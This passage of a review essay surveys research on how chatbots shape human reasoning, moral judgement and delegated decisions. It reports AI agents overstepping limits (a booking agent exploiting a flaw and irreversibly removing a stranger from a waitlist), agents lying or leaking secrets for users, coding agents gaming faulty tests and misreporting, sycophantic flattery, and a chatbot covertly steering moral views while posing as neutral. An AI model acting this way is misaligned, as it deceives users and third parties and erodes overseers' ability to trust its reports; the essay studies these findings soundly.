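By the simplest measures, time pressure did not make people rely on the chatbot more, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to. People under time pressure consulted it slightly less often (49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3%, compared with 74.6%). The time limit mainly hurt people who tried to correct the chatbot. Across all three studies, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time,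 compared with 6.2% under time pressure.

Frequent users who had 30 seconds and a correct answer from the chatbot solved 71.3% of the puzzles, far more than people working alone solved with no time limit. But the frequent users chose to use the chatbot often, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

With the bonus and feedback in Study 3, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart. They still followed wrong answers more often than not. The gap between their scores when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong hardly changed, from 37.8 points to 35.5, because the bonus and feedback raised both scores. Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

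In the pooled data from 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, including a small extra online group, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow it when it was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call "need for cognition", and people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to. These are correlations, and in Study 2 on its own only trust clearly predicted whether people followed the chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which studied people using a chatbot to search for information, also found that trust lowered accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, though it raised accuracy when the chatbot was right.

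### When surrender improves results

Suppose that the AI is right with probability *p*, and that people consult and follow it exactly as they did in Study 1. Their expected score, as a percentage, is then

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

This equals 31.5 + 39.5*p*, which exceeds the unaided score of 45.8 when *p* is greater than 14.3/39.5, or about 0.36. So an AI that is wrong well over half the time could still improve people's results. The chatbot in the experiment, which was right about half the time, did improve them, giving an average score of about 51%.

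People in Study 1 could gain from an AI less accurate than they were because they rejected its wrong answers more often than its right ones. They may also have consulted the chatbot mostly on puzzles they would otherwise have got wrong. Someone who copied every answer could not have gained, because they would have got the same score as the AI.

The calculation depends heavily on behaviour staying fixed. People who find that an AI is usually right will probably consult it more and check it less, which would make its remaining errors more harmful. People who find that it is usually wrong may stop asking. The threshold also rises with a person's own ability, because someone who reasons better unaided has more to lose from bad advice. The people in Study 3 who had the bonus and feedback reasoned better by themselves, scoring 64.2 unaided. Their expected score with the AI is 81.0*p* + 45.5(1 −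 *p*), which exceeds 64.2 only when *p* is above roughly 0.53.

Accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show whether people are deliberating. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the Study 1 formula gives a score of 69%, which is 23 points higher than people scored alone. They would reach that score even if they did no reasoning on many of the puzzles they asked the AI about. That is an excellent result for someone who only wants to solve puzzles. Whether people lose something else when a better judge decides for them is a philosophical question that test scores can't settle.

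### Whether following the chatbot was a mistake

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave told The Capitol Forum that surrendering to the AI makes sense when it is right, as it often is. Their participants had a decent reason to trust ChatGPT, because it is normally good at simple arithmetic puzzles. The researchers therefore had to instruct it to fail, and nobody told the participants this.

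*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) follows Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit in separating a first-order decision, such as which path to take at a fork in a trail, from a second-order decision about how to make that choice. To save effort, people often decide in advance to follow a rule, stick to a routine or delegate the choice to someone else. A participant who thought "ChatGPT is good at these" before the first puzzle, and copied its answers from then on, had made a second-order decision, possibly a careful one.

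Shaw and Nave's main measure cannot distinguish this person from someone who copied without thinking, because it classifies people by their final answers. In the pooled data, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, 73.2% of their answers repeated its error, which counts as surrender. Another 19.7% were correct, which counts as offloading, and the remaining 7.1% were wrong in a different way. The measure therefore counts people as surrendering even if they read the chatbot's explanation closely and found it convincing. It also counts people as offloading if they ignored what the chatbot wrote and solved the puzzle alone, although the theory defines offloading as reasoning *with* the AI's help. And when the chatbot is right, you can't tell from the final answer whether the person checked it.

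The behaviour in Study 3 is harder to defend as a sensible strategy. Those participants saw their mistakes as they made them, could earn money by avoiding them, and still followed most of the wrong answers. But they had only seven puzzles, one of them without the chatbot, so they had little chance to learn how unreliable it was.

The results may also not apply outside the laboratory. Shaw and Nave note that the Cognitive Reflection Test measures one specific kind of thinking, and they list moral judgement among the areas that researchers still need to test. Their participants used the chatbot in a single session, whereas many people now use one every day. Shaw suspects that regular use makes the problem worse, though the puzzle experiments did not test this. He told The Capitol Forum that someone who sees AI do well at coding may come to rely on it for mental health advice, where it is less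 reliable, and so slip from offloading into surrender.

Studies of students offer some suggestive evidence. In focus groups reported in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), some software engineering students said they had stopped evaluating what AI produced and then relied on it even more. Some felt ashamed of this, and one called the AI a "gaslighter" because it was so confident when it was wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students using generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge, and it interprets this as surrender on a large scale. This is plausible, but it infers what students were thinking from how long they studied and what they remembered.

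### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the puzzle experiments directly, but other researchers have run related ones. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) may be the most relevant to deliberation. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but sometimes the best result of thinking about a question is realising that one can't answer it.

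In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that were hard for people to remember and that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, showing the AI's answer automatically lowered the rate from 35% to 1%. With no money at stake, people with AI were correct 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were about two and a half times as confident as people without it.

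Paying ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one helped a little. In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, they consulted the AI less and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People facing the same stakes without AI declined 41% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting the AI's answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But whether it is sensible to trust an adviser depends on what one has reason to believe about it, and the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. The experiments show that trusting the AI did harm, but they don't show that it was irrational. The drop in correct answers is more informative, because it means that some people must have given up an answer they knew, or could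 have worked out, in favour of the AI's.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience that an adviser is bad. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. Because they had answered beforehand, the researchers could see when the chatbot changed someone's mind, which Shaw and Nave could not see for individual answers. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with the others.

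When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted well, relying on the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they did not adjust. The chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Reliance generally began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This suggests the feedback in Study 3 may have mattered more than the money, although the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

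Jones and colleagues also compared chatbots with human advisers, which Shaw and Nave's experiments did not do. People relied on chatbots 83% of the time and on other participants 65% of the time. This gives some support to the idea that people are especially inclined to follow advice from an AI, though the human advisers were other participants rather than experts.

Another experiment supports the suspicion that people check an AI least when it repeats their own mistake. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports that people spent about 63 seconds on a question when the AI's answer was wrong and 71 seconds when it was right. They also asked fewer follow-up questions and felt more confident when the answer was wrong. This may be because the wrong answers matched what people already believed, so they had no reason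 to stop and think.

### Automation bias before chatbots

Psychologists were studying this kind of problem long before chatbots existed. They use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and they distinguish two types of error. If software monitors the drug records on a hospital ward, a nurse makes an error of commission by acting on a false alert that the chart plainly contradicts, and an error of omission by missing a double dose because the software raised no alert.

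Some older studies found similar results. As Marcoccia and colleagues recount, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described in 2010 how people scrutinise an automated aid less as they come to trust it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their errors of commission, much as the bonus and feedback did in Study 3. Dietvorst and colleagues reported the opposite problem in 2015, finding that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it would serve them well. Jones and colleagues' results fit both tendencies, because their participants trusted the chatbot readily until they saw it fail.

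Shaw and Nave think automation bias is too narrow a term for what they observed. Automation bias refers to particular errors, whereas surrender means a person has stopped reasoning, which can happen even when the AI is right. The distinction makes sense in theory, but their clearest evidence for surrender consists of errors of commission, in which people follow an AI's wrong answer, so the experiments do little to separate the two.

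Unlike older aids such as alarms, chatbots explain in fluent prose why their answers are correct. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning* hypothesizes that text which reads smoothly and uses the right medical terms feels more believable, which makes doctors less likely to check it. Jones and colleagues provide indirect support, finding that a conversation with a chatbot changed people's answers substantially more often than a bare statement of which option was correct.

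In their experiments, how much people relied on advice matched its accuracy only when they quickly found out whether it had been right. This feedback is easy to provide for a physics question, but a nurse who takes a chatbot's advice to keep quiet about a colleague's mistake may never find out whether the advice was good.

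## How chatbots change people's moral judgements

In the puzzle experiments, people often adopted a chatbot's answer with little thought. With moral questions, people may think hard and still reach the conclusion the chatbot led them to, because it supplied much of what they thought about. Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot whether to report the colleague's dosing error. The chatbot may recommend reporting it, or discuss the case and raise considerations that favour one side. The nurse may give its opinion extra weight because a machine seems to have no stake in the decision. The chatbot may also agree with whatever the nurse already wanted to do. Experiments have found effects of all these kinds, though it is less clear how often they damage anyone's agency.

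### Argument and manipulation

Changing someone's mind does not in itself weaken their agency, and a person whom no argument could persuade would be a worse moral agent. If a nurse reports an error because a friend pointed out that the same error could kill the next patient, the nurse has recognised a moral reason and acted on it.

Good reasons and manipulation can both change a person's mind. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a worse argument would have worked equally well. Fischer and Ravizza apply a similar test to actions, asking whether the process behind an act would have responded to different reasons. If any fluent paragraph would have persuaded someone, the quality of the reasons made no difference.

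Another useful question is whether the nurse would stand by the new view after learning how the speaker chose what to say. Jurors know that a defence lawyer is paid to argue one side, so they can allow for that and listen to the prosecution as well. They could not do this if the lawyer posed as an impartial expert.

These questions don't always settle whether someone was manipulated, since a manipulator can rely entirely on true and relevant considerations. They are still worth asking about each experiment, because the researchers mostly measured how far people's answers moved, which doesn't show whether people were persuaded or manipulated.

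### Advice and apparent neutrality

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) compared moral advice from AI and human advisers in four studies and found no meaningful difference in their influence. The first study used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Advice based on duty made people more likely to refuse the sacrifice, while advice based on outcomes had little effect. In everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice influenced people's decisions. When an AI and a human adviser disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not by who gave it. Even people who had already decided often changed their decision when the advice opposed it.

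If a friend's advice would have changed the nurse's judgement just as much, it is hard to argue that the chatbot did more damage. The main difference is that a popular chatbot advises millions of people, while a friend advises a handful. Wolff also suggests that people use advice from either source as a shortcut. If so, people often deliberate less over ordinary advice than we like to think.

People might also follow an AI because they see it as an impartial judge. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested this by adapting Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers because everyone else in the room did. Their 165 participants in Russia faced 18 moral dilemmas. One group heard answers from six actors on a video call, and another heard them from a robotic voice that supposedly belonged to an AI. A third group heard the robotic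 voice add a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A control group answered alone. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the robotic voice gave answers that went against common moral norms.

The AI that gave reasons had more influence than the one that gave only answers, by 0.80 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect. The AI that gave reasons did not differ detectably from the human majority, but groups of about 40 people are too small to show that the two were equally influential. The exact effect sizes also deserve some caution because the main measure is puzzling. Venerina and colleagues count people as conforming when their answers are close to a baseline taken from the control group, whom nobody had tried to influence.

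Participants answered aloud and filled in a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, so people often went along with the majority in public while privately disagreeing. In the group whose AI gave reasons, only 2.6% differed, so people seem to have sincerely accepted any influence that AI had.

Since the reasons made the difference, this looks more like persuasion than conformity. But giving reasons can also make an AI seem competent. In interviews, people who heard the AI's reasons described it as knowledgeable about ethics, while people who heard the same answers without reasons called it soulless or badly trained. The experiment did not include a version with fluent but bad reasons, which would have shown whether people were assessing the arguments.

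The participants did not know that the "AI" was a set of prerecorded answers. One who found its explanations helpful still felt that "the authorship was mine". This person may have been right, but a feeling of authorship is weak evidence of authorship. Venerina and colleagues cite earlier work by Krügel and colleagues in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

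### Reasons offered in conversation

Besides adding a sentence of justification to its answer, a chatbot can find out what someone thinks and respond to it. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts on a nine-point scale of immorality. In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to lower a rating above five or raise a rating below five. For the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 rated the acts again about two weeks later.

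| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot discussed something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues report that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, but the data do not show this. Although the effect sizes got larger, the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction.

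Some of the lasting shift towards leniency might have happened without the chatbot. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot was pushing ratings in the same direction. The researchers checked for this drift and found none straight after the conversations, but by the two-week follow-up, high ratings had also fallen for acts that the chatbot had never discussed. The conversations had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

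This study is an unusually good case for separating argument from manipulation because the researchers published the chatbot's hidden instructions. They told the model to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and never to reveal which way it was pushing. It was to make people stricter by raising matters such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences, and more lenient by mentioning pressure on the wrongdoer or information the wrongdoer lacked. The researchers told it to do much of this by asking questions.

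All of these considerations are relevant. Someone who condemns the manager harshly may not have thought about the pressure he was under, and it is reasonable to change a rating by half a point after thinking about it. The problem is that the chatbot presented itself as neutral when it had chosen its side based on the participant's rating. It would have argued the opposite to someone who had rated the same act differently. Participants who believed they were talking to a neutral coach had no reason to look for what it was leaving out.

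Participants found the steering chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the steering, which is plausible, but the ratings are only indirect evidence. Telling people about the steering might not have protected them much, because in another study the researchers cite, biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning about the bias.

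A model can also influence people's moral judgements without being designed to promote a particular verdict. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One based its reasoning on moral rules and duties, and the other on which choice would produce the best overall outcome. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

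To measure people's outlooks, the researchers used a method called process dissociation. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall result, so duty and outcomes conflict. In the other half it does not, so both count against the act. If *C* is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects in the conflicting dilemmas, and *A* is the share they reject in the others, the standard formulas are

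outcome score = *A* − *C*

duty score = *C* / (1 − outcome score)

The outcome score measures how much a better result changes a person's answers. The duty score estimates how often they reject harm when the result doesn't determine their answer. Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts when outcome and duty agree, and five out of ten when they conflict, has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a duty score of 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

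People moved towards the outlook of the chatbot they had talked to. Immediately afterwards, those who had used the duty-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on duty than the other group, and those who had used the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.98 higher on outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in duty scores had shrunk by about two fifths, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their earlier conclusions.

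The outcome-based chatbot succeeded, whereas Wolff found that outcome-based advice had little effect. This may be because participants could ask the chatbot questions and raise objections. They averaged about 49 exchanges each.

In a second study, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone, then considered 11 proposed policies on subjects from abortion to compulsory vaccination. The duty-based chatbot raised people's duty scores, and people with higher duty scores were less willing to vote for each policy. Lyu and colleagues think this is because introducing a new policy feels like taking an action that might be wrong. The outcome-based chatbot had no such indirect effect. This analysis cannot prove that the change in duty scores changed how people intended to vote, since other differences between people could explain part of the link. Still, people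 discussing imaginary dilemmas would probably not expect the conversation to affect their vote on vaccination.

Lyu and colleagues worry that this amounts to covert "moral engineering". We don't usually call it manipulation when a philosophy course changes how students think about vaccination, but a good teacher assigns both Kant and Mill and tells students which is which. Here each person heard only one side, chosen at random. They may have reasoned well about everything they heard and still have been poorly placed to judge between the two outlooks.

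*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a more open form of persuasion. In Japan, 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one, pulling a switch diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge. Participants then watched a video of ChatGPT generating an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged again.

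Across the whole sample, 32% of participants reversed their answer about the switch and 37% reversed theirs about the footbridge. Older adults reversed more often (39% and 41%) than younger adults (23% and 32%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers also counted smaller shifts, older adults moved significantly further than younger adults on the switch dilemma.

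Some of this looks like good reasoning. People were more likely to reverse answers they had found difficult and, in the switch dilemma, answers they had felt unsure about. It makes sense to be more open to objections then. General trust in AI made no detectable difference, so people do not seem to have been deferring to AI as such. But in the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed scored lower on nearly all of the cognitive tests. They may have reversed because they found it harder to answer a well-organised argument, rather than because it convinced them.

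Participants knew that the text came from an AI and argued against their judgement. They learned only afterwards that the researchers had prepared an objection to every possible answer, so some may have believed that the AI had considered their judgement and found it mistaken. An experimenter also reminded them of their answer and then asked them to read the objection aloud, which could make anyone feel that they ought to reconsider. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the AI's arguments with arguments from a human.

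### Agreement that confirms what people want

In all of these experiments, people at least heard something they might not have thought of, but a flattering chatbot can leave them with less to consider. *Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

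Two experiments tested the effects of such agreement. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and an AI's response to it, and answered as though they were the person involved. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got an AI that endorsed their behaviour, and others got one that did not.

On seven-point scales, people with the flattering AI rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. They were also 1.45 and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science* that covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

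Both experiments compared a flattering AI with a less flattering one, and neither had a group without AI, so we can't tell whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologise. Both also measured only intentions. For the live conversations, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

Even so, flattery does worse than the other kinds of influence on the question about worse arguments. If a chatbot would have approved of almost anything the nurse proposed, its approval tells the nurse nothing about whether to report the error, but the nurse may still take it for a second opinion. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which is what people most needed in order to reconsider. Participants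 still rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train models on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally make them more flattering.

### Moral reliance in real conversations

In experiments, researchers decide what the chatbot will argue and who will hear it. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025 to see what people ask for on their own. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation for several risks, including "value judgment distortion potential", which means that a user hands over moral judgements in a way that could let the AI's values override their own. In moderate cases, the user lets the AI decide what is right and wrong. In severe cases, the user does so systematically, with statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

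Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations by Anthropic's estimate. Moderate cases occurred in about 1 in 210 and mild ones in about 1 in 70. But these rates include the many conversations about software and other technical work. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

Users asked Claude "am I wrong?" or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude often gave a definite verdict on someone it knew only from the user's account. Users rarely pushed back. Claude mostly hadn't steered them into this, and Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgement voluntarily. People can weaken their own agency in this way without anyone manipulating them.

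In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having actually adopted a value judgement that was not their own, or of having acted against their values. This suggests that people like the advice but regret the consequences. However, the method partly produces this result, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs.

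In the main sample, the researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. Such cases would be very hard to detect, because a single conversation seldom shows what someone valued beforehand, and a person whose values had shifted might not notice. The study is therefore much better at measuring how often people hand moral judgements over to chatbots than how doing so affects those people.

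Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users sought personal guidance in about 6% of a later sample of a million conversations, from March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a test designed to provoke flattery, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions.

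Users pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships, more often than on other subjects. Across all the guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where users pushed back, compared with 9% of the rest. Some users who pushed back were presumably thinking for themselves and correcting a real mistake, while others kept arguing until they got the answer they wanted.

Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or who people would have asked instead of Claude. About 22% of people mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources, so at least some of them had another opinion to compare with Claude's.

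## Giving AI agents decisions to carry out

A person who takes a chatbot's advice still has to act on it. If a chatbot tells a nurse to keep quiet about a missing dose, the nurse may meet the patient the next morning, feel uneasy and report it after all. Delegation, or handing a task or decision to another party to carry out on one's behalf, can remove this chance to reconsider. The person who delegates, called the principal, sets a goal, and the agent chooses the means. If one of those means wrongs somebody, the principal may find out only afterwards, or never.

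In August 2026, an Australian called Andrew asked an AI agent to book him into a popular morning gym class. Sharma (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that the agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked for. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) reports that the agent could not undo the removal. If Andrew had been booking the class himself, he would have had to decide to remove a stranger from the list, which most people wouldn't do for a gym class.

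### Agents that email and buy for their users

Companies now sell agents like this to consumers. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, in September 2026 for people paying $100 a month and opened them to $20 subscribers in December, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through whichever accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's Muse and a similar assistant from the startup Instinct.

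OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises assistants, called Dots, that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help before the user asks. For example, a Dot might watch someone's internet bill and look for a better deal if the price goes up. Users can still control some steps. Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a ChatGPT wallet. This protects people from unwanted spending, but purchase approval would not have stopped the gym agent, because removing someone from a waitlist costs nothing.

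Taraz and colleagues built a simulated workplace to see what agents do when a vague request conceals a moral problem. Four employees have their agents divide up the work on a project. One of the four, Bob, has repeatedly harassed two of the others, Alice and Carol, who have privately told colleagues that they want to avoid working with him. One of the two women has to work with him anyway. Another agent keeps asking what the real obstacle is. Alice's agent can mislead the others, reveal her secret, refuse to explain, or give in and assign her to work with Bob.

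The main analysis covered 140 agents running on seven models, and 135 of them tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of those, 107 misled the other agents. Some made false claims, such as that Alice was especially well suited to the other task, while others presented a true but minor consideration as the real reason. In 20 cases, the agent had already acknowledged in its written reasoning that its claim was false. Despite an instruction to keep private matters private, 41 of the 135 revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. Across all nine models tested, 31 of 180 agents promised favours that their employee had never authorised.

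Alice might have made any of these choices herself. She might have preferred a small lie to naming Bob in a channel he reads, or decided it was time to tell the manager about him. But she would have known she was choosing. Taraz and colleagues point out that users have little reason to look into how an agent got them what they wanted. We can infer little about ordinary offices from the percentages, since the researchers designed the situation so that no option was fully acceptable and told the agents not to hand the decision back. Instructing the agents never to lie on Alice's behalf made no clear difference.

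### Cheating at dice through a machine

Alice would probably be unhappy to learn what her agent had said. Other principals may be glad to let a machine choose the means, because they can then profit from wrongdoing without ordering it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game that psychologists often use to measure honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

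In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or gave instructions to a simple computer program that reported for them. The researchers varied how people gave those instructions.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Participants who were fully honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | Stated what to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
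| A machine learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. The results among those who did were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to *plausible deniability*. Most people want to think of themselves as honest, and someone who instructs a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one can hardly deny ordering a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention a false number. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan compares this to asking an accountant to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how it is done. She also thinks that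 delegation creates *moral distance*, a feeling of separation from the act, just as sending a drone to steal from a shop might feel different from stealing in person. This could explain why even the explicit rules lowered honesty, a result the researchers had not expected.

The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers, so they don't depend on counting anyone who moved the dial even one notch from accuracy as dishonest. Some people may also have taken a setting marked "maximize profit" as permission to use it, which is harder to rule out. Köbis describes follow-up work, led by Neele Engelmann, in which explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse, but changing the label to "maximize cheating" did. This is some evidence that people were not simply confused about what the machine would do. But the new label could have worked either because it removed their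 excuse or because they inferred from it that the experimenters disapproved.

About half of people delegated however they had to give instructions, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. People didn't seem to seek out vagueness as an excuse for dishonesty, but took advantage of it mainly when it was already available. An interface's design may therefore influence how honestly people behave without changing who uses it.

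The experiments measured honesty, not deliberation, and participants may have thought carefully before turning the dial. But people who reported their own rolls had a new chance to lie, or to stop lying, at nearly every roll, while those who used the dial chose only once, from settings that described cheating only as a degree of interest in profit.

### Machines that rarely refuse

Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. The writers classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same proportion as with explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans.

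Human agents were much less likely than AI agents to follow instructions to cheat, though. The researchers recruited 975 people as agents and paid them to follow the instructions they were given, but about half refused when the instructions called for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The difference remained when the researchers gave the machines the instructions written for humans and gave the humans those written for machines.

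A human agent who refuses to lie for a principal prevents that lie and also shows the principal that somebody else finds the request wrong, which is a reason to reconsider. If the agent always complies, only the principal can object, and the principal may already have stopped thinking about the request.

The fourth study used a tax task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. The machines complied with about 60% of requests to cheat fully by declaring nothing. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across the dice and tax studies.

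Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings, or "guardrails", would stop AI systems from cheating. They tried a general reminder about honesty, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each one either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban worked best, but only when it came at the end of the request. People who want a machine to cheat for them are unlikely to add that ban themselves. A company could add it automatically, but would have to anticipate each kind of cheating.

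In both the dice and the tax studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend that systems always give people this option, perhaps as the default.

### What newer models do

All four language models are several generations old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current agents. Nobody seems to have repeated the dice or tax studies with current models. But researchers have tested a related situation, in which an agent can reach its goal only by cheating, though nobody asks it to cheat.

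*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. For instance, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies leap years, while one of the tests wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. An agent can pass every test by adding a special case for 1900, or it can write the function correctly and report the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts between them, and reported the faulty test in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120.

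A principal can't learn how an agent will act by asking it. GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen the shortcut when the researchers described 200 similar dilemmas and asked what to do. Reading an agent's report afterwards may not help either. The three models in the main analysis that cheated clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of their reports on cheating attempts.

In a follow-up, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents into teams. The share of agents that cheated was 62.9% when a scripted teammate said nothing, 66.2% when the teammate said that it had cheated, and 55.7% when it said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why.

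*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, predicts that dishonesty will increase as people use more artificial delegates, partly because designers build AI systems to please their users. The newer tests suggest that any increase will depend heavily on the model. A user who tells an agent to "make all the tests pass" leaves the choice between honesty and cheating to whichever model is running, probably without realising there is a choice.

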